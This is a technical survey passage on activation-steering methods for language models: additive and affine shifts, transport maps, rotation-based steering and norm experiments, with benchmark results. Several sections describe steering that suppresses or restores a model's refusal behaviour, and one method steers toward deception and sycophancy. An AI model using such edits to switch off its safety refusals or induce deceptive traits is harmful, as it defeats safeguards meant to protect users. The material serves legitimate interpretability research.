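A toxicity test that Herbster and colleagues added after developing the methods gives stronger evidence for selective editing. A prompt telling Llama to abuse people lowered its non-toxicity score to 19.6. SwFC raised it to 85.0, StTP to 83.1 and StMP to 79.0. In a separate test, a judge compared steered and unsteered answers to ordinary instructions, with a 50% win rate meaning no loss of quality. StTP won 44–51% of comparisons across its whole range of strengths, while SwFC won only 6% at the strength used for the toxicity score. The two tests are not perfectly comparable because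 the win rates come from layer 29 and the toxicity scores from layer 26.

These results depend on editing the prompt as well as the response. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the response tokens in Llama, StTP's honesty score fell from 77 to 42 and SwFC's from 75 to 38.

### Matching averages and spreads

Removing a concept from a model's activations differs from steering the model away from it. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model that can no longer distinguish toxic text from harmless text might produce more toxic text. The paper studies affine steering, which replaces an activation h with Wh + b, where W is a matrix and b is a vector. It changes only activations from the source group, such as toxic text, and leaves those from the target group as they are.

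Singh and colleagues prove that if an edit only has to give the source activations the same average as the target activations, adding the difference in means is the smallest such edit, measured by average squared distance. Matching the averages fixes the average shift, and the average squared distance is lowest when every activation moves by exactly that shift.

The proof justifies only one form of additive steering, which adds the full difference to source activations and no others. In practice, researchers often tune the strength and add the vector to every token, including tokens that already resemble the target group.

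A shift also leaves the spread of the activations unchanged. To match the covariance as well, Singh and colleagues derive the map

h ← μ_T + W(h − μ_S), with W = Σ_S^(−1/2) (Σ_S^(1/2) Σ_T Σ_S^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_S^(−1/2)

where μ_S and μ_T are the source and target averages and Σ_S and Σ_T their covariance matrices. In one dimension, W is just the ratio of the standard deviations. If the source values have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the target values have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, the map sends 1 to 3 and 3 to 7. A shift would send them to 4 and 6.

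The same formula gives the optimal transport map between two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, which turns one into the other while moving points the least average squared distance. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, note that the map reduces to a pure shift when the two covariances are equal. *SAKE* (2025) uses this kind of map to edit what a model knows.

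In GPT-2 Large, matching the covariance as well as the mean reduced toxicity more than shifting the mean alone, but it also raised perplexity more. Singh and colleagues edited the last layer's activation whenever it was closer to the toxic average than to the non-toxic one. The share of toxic continuations fell from 25% to 16% with the shift alone, and to 9% when the edit also matched the covariance. Perplexity rose from 24.7 to 28.0 with the shift and to 30.7 with both. Neither edit had a strength setting in this experiment, so it is unclear whether a larger shift would have reduced toxicity as much as matching both.

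### Activation Transport

A full covariance matrix is hard to estimate for activations with thousands of entries. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, introduced a simpler method called Activation Transport, which treats each entry separately. It sorts the entry's values on the source examples and on the target examples, pairs the smallest with the smallest and so on, and fits a straight line T(a) = ωa + β through the pairs. It fits the layers in order, so that each map allows for the edits before it. The edit is:

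h ← (1 − λ)h + λT(h)

At λ = 0 activations do not change, and at λ = 1 each one moves all the way to its fitted destination. In the one-dimensional example above, T(a) = 2a + 1, so a value of 3 moves to 7 at λ = 1 and to 5 at λ = 0.5. In affine steering, λ is therefore the fraction of the full move, and its meaning does not depend on the size of a layer's activations.

Rodríguez and colleagues call this version Linear-AcT and compare it with Mean-AcT, which fixes ω at 1. Mean-AcT's formula simplifies to h + λ(μ_T − μ_S), which is ordinary additive steering with an unnormalised difference in means. So λ can be set on a scale from 0 to 1 without any rescaling. The practical question is whether λ = 1 works best.

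Rodríguez and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B towards seven concepts and used another model to check whether each concept appeared in the text. Linear-AcT worked best near λ = 1, where the median success rate was 87%. Mean-AcT peaked near 2.5, and it took a strength of about 5 to get a similar result with inference-time intervention, the 2023 method that shifts attention-head activations.

On other tasks, rescaling made little difference. Linear-AcT cut the share of toxic continuations from Gemma from 4.17% to 0.56%, and Mean-AcT cut it to 0.54%. Both lowered MMLU scores by between 1.5 and 2 points. On a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, Linear-AcT raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 25.5% to 33.2%, and Mean-AcT raised it to 32.9%.

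The method also worked on image generators. To learn a style, Rodríguez and colleagues used activations for ordinary captions as the source and activations for captions with added style words as the target. In SDXL, the share of images that a classifier labelled with the intended style rose from about 12% to 95%, while the images kept about 80% of their similarity to the original caption. The effect was strongest at λ = 1 in both SDXL and a second generator, FLUX, whereas inference-time intervention worked best at a strength of 2 in SDXL and 1 in FLUX.

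Activation Transport could also remove unwanted objects. Image generators often draw a pink elephant when the prompt says there isn't one, and raising λ made the elephant gradually disappear. Inference-time intervention had to be so strong to remove the elephant that the rest of the image lost its content.

### Later transport methods

Activation Transport fits each layer's map without considering its effect on later layers. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces LinEAS, which instead trains all the maps together so that the activations match those of the target examples at every layer. LinEAS keeps the λ scale. With 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences, it cut the toxicity of Gemma 2 2B on a difficult set of prompts from 13.4% to 4.0%, compared with 7.8% for Linear-AcT. On DeepSeek 7B, it did slightly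 worse than Linear-AcT (12.1% against 11.1%). Training took 564 seconds, compared with 16 for Linear-AcT.

LinEAS had a clearer advantage when Rodríguez and colleagues combined maps for two concepts, such as "elephant" and "football". Both concepts appeared in 19% of the texts steered with LinEAS and 1.3% of those steered with Linear-AcT, although Linear-AcT produced a single concept more often (82% against 73%). Ten people also judged which steered images best combined the prompt with the style, and they chose LinEAS over Linear-AcT and inference-time intervention 63% of the time.

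Mapping each entry with a straight line may still push some activations the wrong way. In a case study, *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) used a score to flag such activations and reversed the transport map for them. This beat the original Activation Transport in every case tested, even though the score was designed for steering vectors.

Another limitation is that a concept such as toxicity may occupy several separate regions of activation space. Abdullaev and colleagues address this with CHaRS, which divides the source and target activations into clusters and computes a shift for each source cluster. It then moves each new activation by a weighted mix of these shifts, with more weight on nearby clusters. Abdullaev and colleagues reported less toxicity with CHaRS than with Linear-AcT, but did not compare it with the plain difference in means on that task.

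Makarov (2026) made that comparison in *One Vector or Many?*, using two models of about 2 billion parameters. He first proved that the cluster shifts, weighted by cluster size, always average to the difference in means. CHaRS can therefore differ from plain addition only for activations whose weights depart from the cluster sizes, and at its default settings the weights hardly depart from them. CHaRS was statistically equivalent to Mean-AcT in all eight of Makarov's tests, which allowed differences of up to 10% in toxicity and 2% in perplexity.

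Makarov then built a version with 32 clusters that relied much more on the nearest ones. At a strength of 3, it left 37–39% less toxicity than the difference in means in Gemma and 51–61% less in Granite, though one of two further toxicity classifiers did not confirm the gain in Gemma. Its text was also slightly more fluent than that of plain addition at the strength plain addition needed to reach the same toxicity. Another map built from the same clusters moved every token in nearly the same way and still left up to 30% less toxicity than the difference in means, so part of the improvement may come from a better single vector rather than from treating tokens differently.

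## Rotating activations within a subspace

A rotation changes an activation's direction but keeps its length, whereas the edits described so far can change both. Evidence that models represent concepts mainly through direction supports this approach. Aparin and Gaintseva trained probes on seven language models and found that removing length information barely affected the probes' accuracy, while probes given only the length did little better than chance. Length still affects how stable a steered model is.

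### Addition and ablation as rotations

An activation h and a concept direction s define a plane, and h splits into two perpendicular parts within it: (s·h)s, which lies along s, and a remainder h⊥. Adding αs changes only the first part:

h + αs = (s·h + α)s + h⊥

The result lies in the same plane as h and s. Rescaling it to the original length therefore gives a rotated copy of h. Its new angle θ′ to s satisfies

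tan θ′ = ‖h⊥‖ / (s·h + α)

The new angle θ′ approaches 0° as α grows and 180° as α becomes more negative. Unless h already lies along s, the old and new angles are both strictly between 0° and 180°, so addition turns the activation by less than 180°. Ablation leaves only h⊥, which is 90° from s. Vu and Nguyen use this derivation to present addition and ablation as special cases of rotation.

In the earlier example with s = (1, 0), adding 3s to (3, 4) gives (6, 4), which reduces the angle to s from 53.1° to 33.7°. Rotating (3, 4) to the same angle gives (4.16, 2.77). Both results have a concept score of 0.83. Rotation keeps the length at 5 but reduces the second component from 4 to 2.77, while addition lengthens the activation and leaves that component unchanged.

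The next block receives the same direction in both cases, but the longer activation in the residual stream dilutes what later layers add.

### Angular Steering

Vu and Nguyen's method, Angular Steering, uses one fixed plane for the whole model instead of the plane through h and s, which changes with every activation. They also argue that the plane through h and s may contain other strong features that steering would disturb.

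To find the first axis, they run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts and record the last prompt token's activation after each of the two normalisation steps in every layer. The difference between the two sets' mean activations at each step gives a candidate direction. They choose the candidate with the highest average cosine similarity to the others and scale it to unit length to get b₁, the concept direction.

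To get the second axis, b₂, Vu and Nguyen apply PCA to the candidates, take the first component, remove its part along b₁ and scale the remainder to unit length. The resulting plane contains the chosen direction and the main direction in which the candidates vary between layers.

Rotating by an angle φ within this plane multiplies h by the matrix

R = I − (b₁b₁ᵀ + b₂b₂ᵀ) + [b₁ b₂] R_φ [b₁ b₂]ᵀ

where R_φ is the ordinary two-dimensional rotation matrix, with rows (cos φ, −sin φ) and (sin φ, cos φ). The first two terms keep everything outside the plane as it was. The last term finds the activation's two coordinates in the plane, rotates them and puts them back.

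In practice, Vu and Nguyen do not turn every activation by the same amount. They choose a target angle θ and move every activation to it. If p is the part of h inside the plane, the edit is:

h ← h − p + ‖p‖(cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

Suppose b₁ and b₂ are the first two coordinate axes in three dimensions. The activation (3, 4, 12) has length 13, and its part in the plane of b₁ and b₂ has length 5. Rotating the activation within that plane to a target angle of 0° gives (5, 0, 12), 90° gives (0, 5, 12) and 180° gives (−5, 0, 12). All three results have length 13, and the third coordinate stays at 12.

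In this example, no angle can raise the activation's concept score above 5/13, or about 0.38, because rotation only redirects the part of the activation that already lies in the plane. If that part is small, rotating it by any angle hardly changes the activation. Adding enough of the concept vector can raise the score above this limit.

The adaptive variant rotates an activation only if its component along b₁ is positive, so it leaves (−3, 4, 12) unchanged. Both variants act on the output of every normalisation step, so they change the copy of the stream that enters each block, not the stream itself. They affect later layers only through what the blocks add to the stream. Because normalisation has already made the activations similar in length, Vu and Nguyen can use one plane and one angle throughout the model. The adaptive variant slowed text generation by less than 4%.

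### Behaviour around the circle

Vu and Nguyen tested six chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, steering in 10-degree steps around the circle. Refusal, their main test behaviour, was strong on one arc of the circle and weak on the opposite arc in all six models, although the effect was smallest in Gemma 2 9B.

They also steered emotions, using a plane built from happy and sad examples. Happiness scores from a separate emotion classifier were low at 0°, rose until 140° and stayed high until 290°, then happiness disappeared by 310°. The angle is a bounded setting, but equal steps do not have equal effects.

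The choice of plane affected steering. In five of the six models, rotation in a plane spanned by two random directions had little or no effect on refusal, and in the sixth, Qwen2.5-3B, it produced erratic and often incoherent text. Keeping the concept direction but replacing b₂ with a random axis made steering weaker and less smooth in most models, so the choice of b₂ matters too. Vu and Nguyen acknowledge that they choose b₂ heuristically.

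Side effects were measured on six shortened benchmarks of 100 questions each, covering knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. With adaptive steering, accuracy stayed close to normal at all rotation angles in most models. The exception was Qwen2.5-3B, which lost accuracy on all six benchmarks between 160° and 280°. Without the adaptive condition, both 3-billion-parameter models often wrote incoherent text or switched to another language, while the larger models remained coherent.

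Vu and Nguyen also compared their fixed plane with the plane through h and s. They scored the steered text by its perplexity under the unsteered model. Ordinary text from Qwen2.5-7B had a perplexity of 2.6. Across all angles, text steered in the fixed plane averaged 2.1 and never exceeded 2.7, while text steered in the plane through h and s averaged 4.8 and reached 33.5. Moving the target by 10° changed perplexity by 0.06 on average in the fixed plane and by 2.4 in the other plane.

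They attribute this gap to unrelated features in the plane through h and s, but the size of the edit is another possible cause. That plane contains the entire activation, so a target of 0° or 180° replaces the activation with s or −s, while rotation in the fixed plane can change only part of it. The same angle is therefore a much larger edit in the plane through h and s, and the comparison does not show which plane does less damage for a given amount of control.

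In a separate comparison, Vu and Nguyen applied adaptive rotation and addition at all layers in the same plane, the one through h and s, and tuned the strength of each. On one of their two classifiers of harmful responses, the two methods scored identically in all six models. On the other, rotation scored about one or two percentage points higher in two models and the same in the rest. The derivation predicts this when both edits can reach the same angles. Rotation's advantage in this comparison was that it was easier to tune, since it needed one bounded angle, while addition needed an unbounded coefficient suited to each layer.

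### Selective Steering

Dang and Ngo (2026) argue in *Selective Steering* that Angular Steering damages small models because it is applied at every layer and because its formula for moving an activation to a target angle fails to preserve the activation's length.

The second objection, that the formula changes an activation's length, is mistaken. The proof shows only that the formula changes most activations when the target is 0°. An activation can change without changing length, as when (3, 4, 12) becomes (5, 0, 12). The formula replaces the part inside the plane with another vector of equal length and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged, so the total length stays the same.

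Dang and Ngo's own edit uses the full rotation matrix, which turns every activation by the same offset. An offset of 0° leaves (3, 4, 12) unchanged, and an offset of 90° gives (−4, 3, 12). Two activations that are 30° apart in the plane stay 30° apart after the edit, whereas rotating both to a target angle would remove that difference.

Dang and Ngo tested both formulas at the same layers and with the same number of degrees. With the offset, a classifier found the intended change in refusal behaviour in 74%, 85% and 68% of responses from three models, compared with at most 3% with the target angle. But they had chosen the number of degrees to suit the offset, and turning an activation by 200° is a different edit from moving it to the 200° position. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of length or show how well a target angle could work with its own best setting.

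The choice of layers has better support. Dang and Ngo compute the average activation for each of the two sets of prompts and steer only the layers where the two averages have opposite signs along the concept direction. In early layers, the two sets overlap near zero, so the direction does not yet distinguish them. With the offset held constant, steering every layer produced the intended change in 31%, 55% and 28% of responses, well below the rates for the selected layers. Steering a random half of the layers produced it in at most 2%. The angle was again the one that worked best for the selected layers, which biases the comparison somewhat in their favour.

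Selective Steering's advantage in general ability depended on the model and on which version of Angular Steering it was compared with. On 100 school mathematics problems, with each method at its most effective angle, Gemma 2 2B solved 70% without steering, 69% with Selective Steering, 8% with adaptive Angular Steering and none with the plain version. Gemma 2 9B solved 93% without steering, with Selective Steering and with adaptive Angular Steering, but none with the plain version.

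Selective Steering also kept perplexity below a preset limit at every angle in all eight models, which neither version of Angular Steering did. But its text was sometimes more repetitive. In Llama 3.1 8B, 10.7% of four-word sequences were repeats, compared with 6.5% for adaptive Angular Steering.

### Spherical Steering

*Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) again works in the plane through h and s, but turns each activation only part of the way towards s. Activations of equal length lie on a sphere, and the method moves each one along the shortest arc on its surface. The plain-language summary of the paper compares this to turning a compass needle without changing its length.

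Let ĥ be the activation scaled to unit length and θ its angle to s. A setting t between 0 and 1 gives the fraction of that angle to cover:

ĥ′ = [sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ] ĥ + [sin(tθ) / sin θ] s

Multiplying ĥ′ by the original length gives the edited activation, which lies at an angle of (1 − t)θ from s. With t = 0.37, the activation (3, 4) becomes (4.16, 2.77), as in the earlier example. At t = 1, every activation points along s, so its direction no longer carries any other information.

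A confidence gate sets t separately for each token. If c is the activation's concept score, the gate computes a number δ between −1 and 1, which is high when the activation points away from s. You and colleagues define it through two exponentials, but it simplifies to δ = −tanh(κc), where κ controls how sharply it responds. Tokens with δ at or below a threshold β stay unchanged. For the others,

t = α(δ − β) / (1 − β)

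where α now sets the largest fraction of the angle that the edit can cover. Suppose that κ is 5, β is 0.3 and α is 0.8. A token with a concept score of −0.2 then has a δ of 0.76 and moves 53% of the way to s, while a token with a score of 0.2 does not move.

You et al. tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They built s from the difference in means between true and false answers. Two judge models rated freely written answers for truthfulness and informativeness. Figures in the table are percentages, and the multiple-choice column averages three scores.

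| Model and method | Multiple choice | Truthful | Informative | Truthful × informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no steering | 38.2 | 82.3 | 58.6 | 48.2 |
| Inference-time intervention | 42.0 | 89.7 | 45.0 | 40.3 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 40.5 | 84.6 | 58.7 | 49.7 |
| Spherical Steering | 53.2 | 82.1 | 66.6 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no steering | 39.2 | 83.7 | 88.9 | 74.4 |
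| Inference-time intervention | 43.1 | 99.6 | 68.1 | 67.8 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 43.2 | 99.0 | 68.6 | 68.0 |
| Spherical Steering | 51.6 | 88.0 | 88.4 | 77.8 |

Spherical Steering raised multiple-choice scores much more than either additive method. Results for written answers were less consistent. In Llama, the answers became more informative but no more truthful. In Qwen, the additive methods made nearly every answer truthful but reduced informativeness, while Spherical Steering improved truthfulness less and barely reduced informativeness. The methods may therefore represent different points on the same trade-off.

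Comparing the methods at several strengths is more informative. You et al. steered Llama 3.1 8B with ungated rotation and with addition at ten strengths, and measured the drop in the activations' effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions they spread over. When both methods had lowered effective rank by about 50, rotation was 8 to 10 percentage points more accurate on multiple-choice questions. Rotation also improved written answers over much of the range, while addition left them unchanged or made them worse. Effective rank is an indirect measure of damage because it describes the activations rather than the text.

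Keeping the activations' length constant did not prevent oversteering. In another sweep, on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, raising α from 0.4 to 1 increased the share of truthful answers from 49% to 97% but cut the share of informative ones from 97% to 12%. The product of the two peaked at an α of 0.5. In Qwen, much of the protection at high strength came from leaving some tokens unrotated. Ungated rotation began to harm written answers at an α above 0.6, while a gate with a β of 0.3 kept their quality stable up to an α of 1.

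Steering three layers of the Llama chat model instead of one raised the combined score for written answers from 52.2 to 74.4, almost entirely because the answers became more informative. Multiple-choice accuracy changed by only about two points. Both measures fell with four or five layers.

Spherical Steering takes the shortest route to a given concept score, but many other activations have the same length and score. In three dimensions, they form a circle around s, like a line of latitude around a pole. COAST, the method in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, searches this set for the activation that should disturb other features least. It starts from one point in the set and follows a gradient within it, penalizing movement in directions where activations normally vary a lot. Every step keeps the chosen concept score exactly, and the search can leave the plane through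 h and s.

### One rotation for several traits

The simplest way to make a model's answers both concise and expert is to add one steering vector for each trait, but the vectors can interfere. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) found that in Llama 3.2 3B, the longest of several trait vectors was up to 2.8 times as long as the shortest, so it would dominate the sum. The vectors for "concise" and "expert" also partly cancelled, with a cosine of −0.45 at one layer.

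ORBIT builds one subspace for all the traits, using two axes per trait, so K traits give at most 2K dimensions. One axis is the trait's difference in means, and the other is the main direction in which its example differences vary. A singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions spanning a set of vectors, combines these axes into an orthonormal basis.

For each token, ORBIT measures the activation's component along every trait direction. It weights each trait by the size of its component if that component is negative, and by zero otherwise. The weighted sum of the trait directions gives a target direction. ORBIT then rotates the part of the activation inside the subspace to point along the target, without changing its length, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

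Suppose two traits lie along the first two coordinate axes. The activation (−3, −1, 5) lacks both, so the weights are 3 and 1 and the result is (3, 1, 5). The activation (−3, 4, 5) lacks only the first trait, so the target is the first axis alone and the result is (5, 0, 5). The edit adds the missing trait but removes the component for the trait that was already present.

Rotation has little effect when only a small part of the activation lies inside the subspace, a limitation Angular Steering shares. ORBIT therefore has an optional boost that adds a vector for each missing trait after the rotation, but the boosted edit no longer preserves the activation's length.

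Ghasemi and colleagues steered three models towards combinations of five conversational tones, such as casual and empathetic, and of five personality traits, including humour, empathy and deception. For the summed vectors, they searched for the largest strength that kept the text coherent. A language model rated from 0 to 10 how strongly each answer showed the intended qualities. The table gives the average ratings when they steered three qualities at once.

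| Model | Tones: none | Tones: summed vectors | Tones: ORBIT | Traits: none | Traits: summed vectors | Traits: ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.79 | 1.92 | 2.33 | 3.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.21 | 5.62 | 5.59 | 1.79 | 1.84 | 3.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.16 | 5.74 | 5.65 | 1.86 | 2.21 | 3.83 |

ORBIT did clearly better on personality traits, with similar or better coherence in most cases. On tones, summed vectors matched or slightly beat its average rating in two of the three models. But an average can be high even when one tone improves at the expense of another. On a measure that is positive only when every intended quality improves, ORBIT scored above zero in all three models, and summed vectors scored below zero.

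Most of the gain on personality traits seems to come from the boost. In a test on pairs of traits in Qwen, the model scored 2.13 without steering (summed vectors at zero strength). ORBIT scored 2.43 with rotation alone and 3.51 with its usual boost, while coherence fell from 86 to 82. Doubling the boost raised the score to 4.12 but cut coherence to 57.

The effects were also modest without the boost when Ghasemi and colleagues steered Llama 3 8B towards helpful, coherent and concise answers. On a judge's scale of 0 to 4, helpfulness stayed at 3.47, coherence rose from 3.68 to 3.76, and verbosity fell from 2.71 to 2.50.

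The joint subspace may still help. Ghasemi and colleagues also combined separate rotations for empathy and sycophancy, either applying one after the other or adding their changes. Every version left sycophancy at about its unsteered rating of 1.9, while ORBIT raised it to 3.4 and gave the highest rating for empathy. The boost may also have contributed to this difference. With "concise" and "expert", which conflict more, ORBIT's average rating was 7.03, barely above the 6.91 of the best simple combination.

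ORBIT can also strengthen one quality while suppressing another by reversing the sign of a trait direction. In Llama 3.2 3B, it raised the rating for a casual tone from 1.5 to 8.2 and lowered the rating for an expert tone from 7.3 to 1.4. Coherence fell from 95 to 84.

### Learning the subspace and the rotation

Angular Steering and ORBIT both derive their subspaces from differences between example activations. Bunin, Bylinkin and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering*, instead learn the subspace and the rotation by gradient descent. Their edit multiplies each activation by

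M = I + B(Q − I)Bᵀ

where B has n columns, which are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace, and Q is an n-by-n rotation matrix. Bᵀ reads off the activation's n coordinates in the subspace, Q − I gives the change that the rotation makes to them, and B carries that change back into the full space. Components outside the subspace stay the same, and the length of the activation never changes. With n = 2, B = [b₁ b₂] and Q = R_φ, M is exactly the matrix for rotating by an offset in Angular Steering's plane.

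The set of all matrices with n perpendicular unit columns is called a Stiefel manifold, which gives the method its name. An ordinary gradient step would produce a matrix outside this set, so Bunin and colleagues project each gradient onto the directions that the constraint allows, take a step and then restore the columns to perpendicular unit vectors. They treat Q in a similar way, so M is an exact rotation throughout training. Training starts with Q = I, so M is initially the identity matrix and the model is unchanged.

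A full rotation matrix for activations with 4,096 entries would need about 16.8 million numbers per layer. With an eight-dimensional subspace, B and Q together need about 33,000. The model can compute the rotated activation directly as h + B((Q − I)Bᵀh), without building M.

Multiplying by the transpose of M reverses the edit, because M applies the same rotation to every activation. Moving activations to a target angle has no inverse. If the first two coordinates span Angular Steering's plane, a target of 0° turns both (3, 4, 12) and (4, 3, 12) into (5, 0, 12), and the original activation can't be recovered from the result.

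## Separating the effects of direction and length

*Householder Pseudo-Rotation* (2024) and later rotation methods assume that an activation's direction carries the concept and that keeping its length protects the rest of the model. Most comparisons of rotation with addition cannot test the second assumption because the methods also differ in their planes, layers or choice of tokens. Aparin and Gaintseva used the same concept direction and layer throughout and varied only the operation.

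### Six operations in one plane

Three quantities describe an activation h relative to a concept direction s: its norm ‖h‖, its concept score c, and its orthogonal remainder h⊥, the part at right angles to s. If v is the remainder scaled to unit length, then

h = ‖h‖(c s + √(1 − c²) v)

With s = (1, 0), the remainder of (3, 4) is (0, 4). In the table, γ is a target concept score, θ is the starting angle between h and s, and Δθ is a fixed angle to turn by.

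| Operation | Edited activation | Same for every token | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | h + αs | α | changes |
| Renormalised addition | ‖h‖(h + αs) / ‖h + αs‖ | α | kept |
| Matched addition | h + αs, with α computed for each token | γ | changes |
| Spherical | ‖h‖(γs + √(1 − γ²) v) | γ | kept |
| Fixed-angle | ‖h‖(cos θ′ s + sin θ′ v), with θ′ = max(θ − Δθ, 0) | Δθ | kept |
| Spherical with a norm factor | β‖h‖(γs + √(1 − γ²) v) | γ and β | multiplied by β |

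The spherical operation is simpler than Spherical Steering (You et al.). It has no gate, and it moves every token to the same concept score, which lowers the score of any token that was already above it. The results therefore concern the geometry and do not test the gated method.

Matched addition reaches the target score with

α = ‖h‖(γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c)

For the vector (3, 4) and a target score of 0.95, α is 9.17 and the result is (12.17, 4). The remainder stays at 4, but the norm rises from 5 to 12.8. The spherical operation gives (4.75, 1.56), which has the same direction as (12.17, 4) and keeps the original norm, but less than half of the remainder is left. Plain addition uses one α for all tokens, so their scores vary instead of all matching the target.

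The choice between rotation and addition hardly matters when the target score is low. If an activation starts at right angles to s, rotating it to a score of 0.3 keeps 95% of the remainder, while matched addition lengthens the activation by 5%. At a score of 0.7, rotation keeps 71% of the remainder, while addition lengthens the activation by 40%.

### What probes read from direction and length

The experiment covered seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For each model and dataset, Aparin and Gaintseva computed s as a difference in means from 256 pairs of examples and edited the activations three-quarters of the way up the model. The four datasets were TruthfulQA, two sets of film reviews for sentiment (SST-2 and IMDB), and CivilComments for toxicity.

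Before steering, they trained linear probes to recognise each concept from the raw activation, the activation scaled to unit length, or its original length alone. For SST-2 in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were 92.5%, 92.4% and 53.4% accurate, respectively. Across all 28 combinations of model and dataset, scaling to unit length changed accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points, and probes given only the length were 45% to 58% accurate, close to guessing.

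The same was true of Gemma 2 9B, whose norms vary far more. The standard deviation of the last prompt token's norm was 53% of the average, compared with 6–9% in the other models. However, the probes on Gemma's full activations reached only 58–75%, so their scores had less room to fall. Also, a linear probe on a single number can only set a cut-off, so it would miss a concept associated with intermediate norms.

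An activation's length carries some information about grammar. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (Vardhan and Sai Teja, 2026) trained probes to identify a word's part of speech in Pythia-410M, a small language model. Accuracy was 82.3% with the full activation, 81.6% with direction alone and 29.7% with length alone, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Length also correlated weakly (0.14) with how deeply a word was nested in the structure of its sentence.

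These probes show where a concept can be read, but leave open whether changing the norm harms the model. That question needs an intervention.

### Equal concept scores, different norms

Aparin and Gaintseva steered the models to concept scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. For the three operations that apply a fixed amount, they searched for the amount that gave the same average score. They measured efficacy by multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA and by the share of positive or non-toxic continuations on the other datasets. They measured side effects by perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages and accuracy on 300 MMLU questions.

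At low concept scores, matched addition and the spherical operation had similar side effects. At high scores, matched addition usually had much lower perplexity and higher MMLU accuracy, and the two methods had comparable task results on average. In a summary of the work, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) report that the spherical operation did better than matched addition on the steering tasks when the target score was small.

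Because these two operations produce the same direction for every token, only the norm can explain the difference. To vary the norm, Aparin and Gaintseva multiplied the spherical result by a factor β of 0.9, 1, 1.1 or 1.2. The table compares strict norm preservation (β = 1) with β = 1.2. Perplexity is given as a multiple of the unsteered model's, and task changes are in percentage points.

| Target concept score | Perplexity, β = 1 | Perplexity, β = 1.2 | Task change, β = 1 | Task change, β = 1.2 |
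|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.59 | +0.84 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.03 | +6.02 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.72 | +7.33 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.45 | +4.83 |

At a concept score of 0.7, raising β from 1 to 1.2 cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while shortening the activations to β = 0.9 raised it to 262.5 times normal. Task results differed by at most 2.5 points across the four values of β, so the norm affected fluency much more than it affected the steered behaviour. Perplexity followed the same pattern at a higher level in Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, where it fell from 453 to 282 times normal.

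But a model with 84 times its normal perplexity is still unusable. The norm factor β helps most at a strength too high for practical use, where even the task results are worse than at 0.3. At 0.3, the models had already made most of their gains, and β made almost no difference. Raising the strength from 0.3 to 0.5 at β = 1 added less than one point but more than quadrupled perplexity. At 0.5, a β of 1.2 cut perplexity by about a fifth, which is useful but much less than the headline reduction.

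The best factor at high strength may also be above 1.2, since perplexity was still falling at that value. Matched addition is equivalent to the spherical operation with a different β for each token. For an activation that starts at right angles to s, that β is 1.4 at a score of 0.7.

### The capacity hypothesis

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that an activation's norm partly determines how much information it can represent. On this view, strong steering at a fixed norm fills most of the activation with the concept and leaves too little room for the context, while an activation with a larger norm has room for both. In their summary, they call this hypothesis "one possible interpretation".

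The hypothesis fits the perplexity results, but "capacity" cannot mean that a larger norm gives the next block more information about the context. Multiplying (4.75, 1.56) by 1.2 gives (5.70, 1.87), so the concept component and the remainder grow by the same factor. RMSNorm then removes that factor, and the next block receives the same input for every β.

The norm does change how far later updates turn the activation. Figliolia and Millidge describe this effect in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026). Suppose the later layers add (0, 3) in total. The shorter activation becomes (4.75, 4.56), with a concept score of 0.72, and the longer one becomes (5.70, 4.87), with a score of 0.76.

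In these models, β can affect the output only by changing the activation's size relative to later updates. Perplexity may be lower because later layers respond badly to an unnatural direction, and a longer activation weakens their response. A longer activation would also weaken useful updates, and the experiment did not measure which effect was larger.

Later layers may also cancel part of the added concept. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer's output partly opposes that of the layer before it. When they doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. If later layers removed the concept component, (12.17, 4) would be left with its remainder of 4, while (4.75, 1.56) would be left with only 1.56. This may matter little here, though, because the opposition was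 strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, and Aparin and Gaintseva steered after that point.

### Why renormalising an added vector changes little

Plain and renormalised addition had similar task results and perplexity at every average concept score. For each token, both methods produce the same direction, so the next block receives the same input. They differ only in how much they dilute later updates. Aparin and Gaintseva state in their summary that renormalising worsens text quality, but in the paper they describe the two sets of results as very close, so any loss of quality is probably small.

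Matched addition and the spherical operation share a direction but diverge at high scores, so shared direction is not the whole explanation. The difference may come from unusual tokens. When activations have similar norms and starting scores, plain and matched addition are nearly the same edit, and their norm-preserving versions are nearly the same as each other. But in Llama and Qwen models, the activation of a text's first token typically has a much larger norm than the others. Adding a fixed vector barely turns that activation, whether or not the result is renormalised, while an operation with a target score turns it as far as the target requires.

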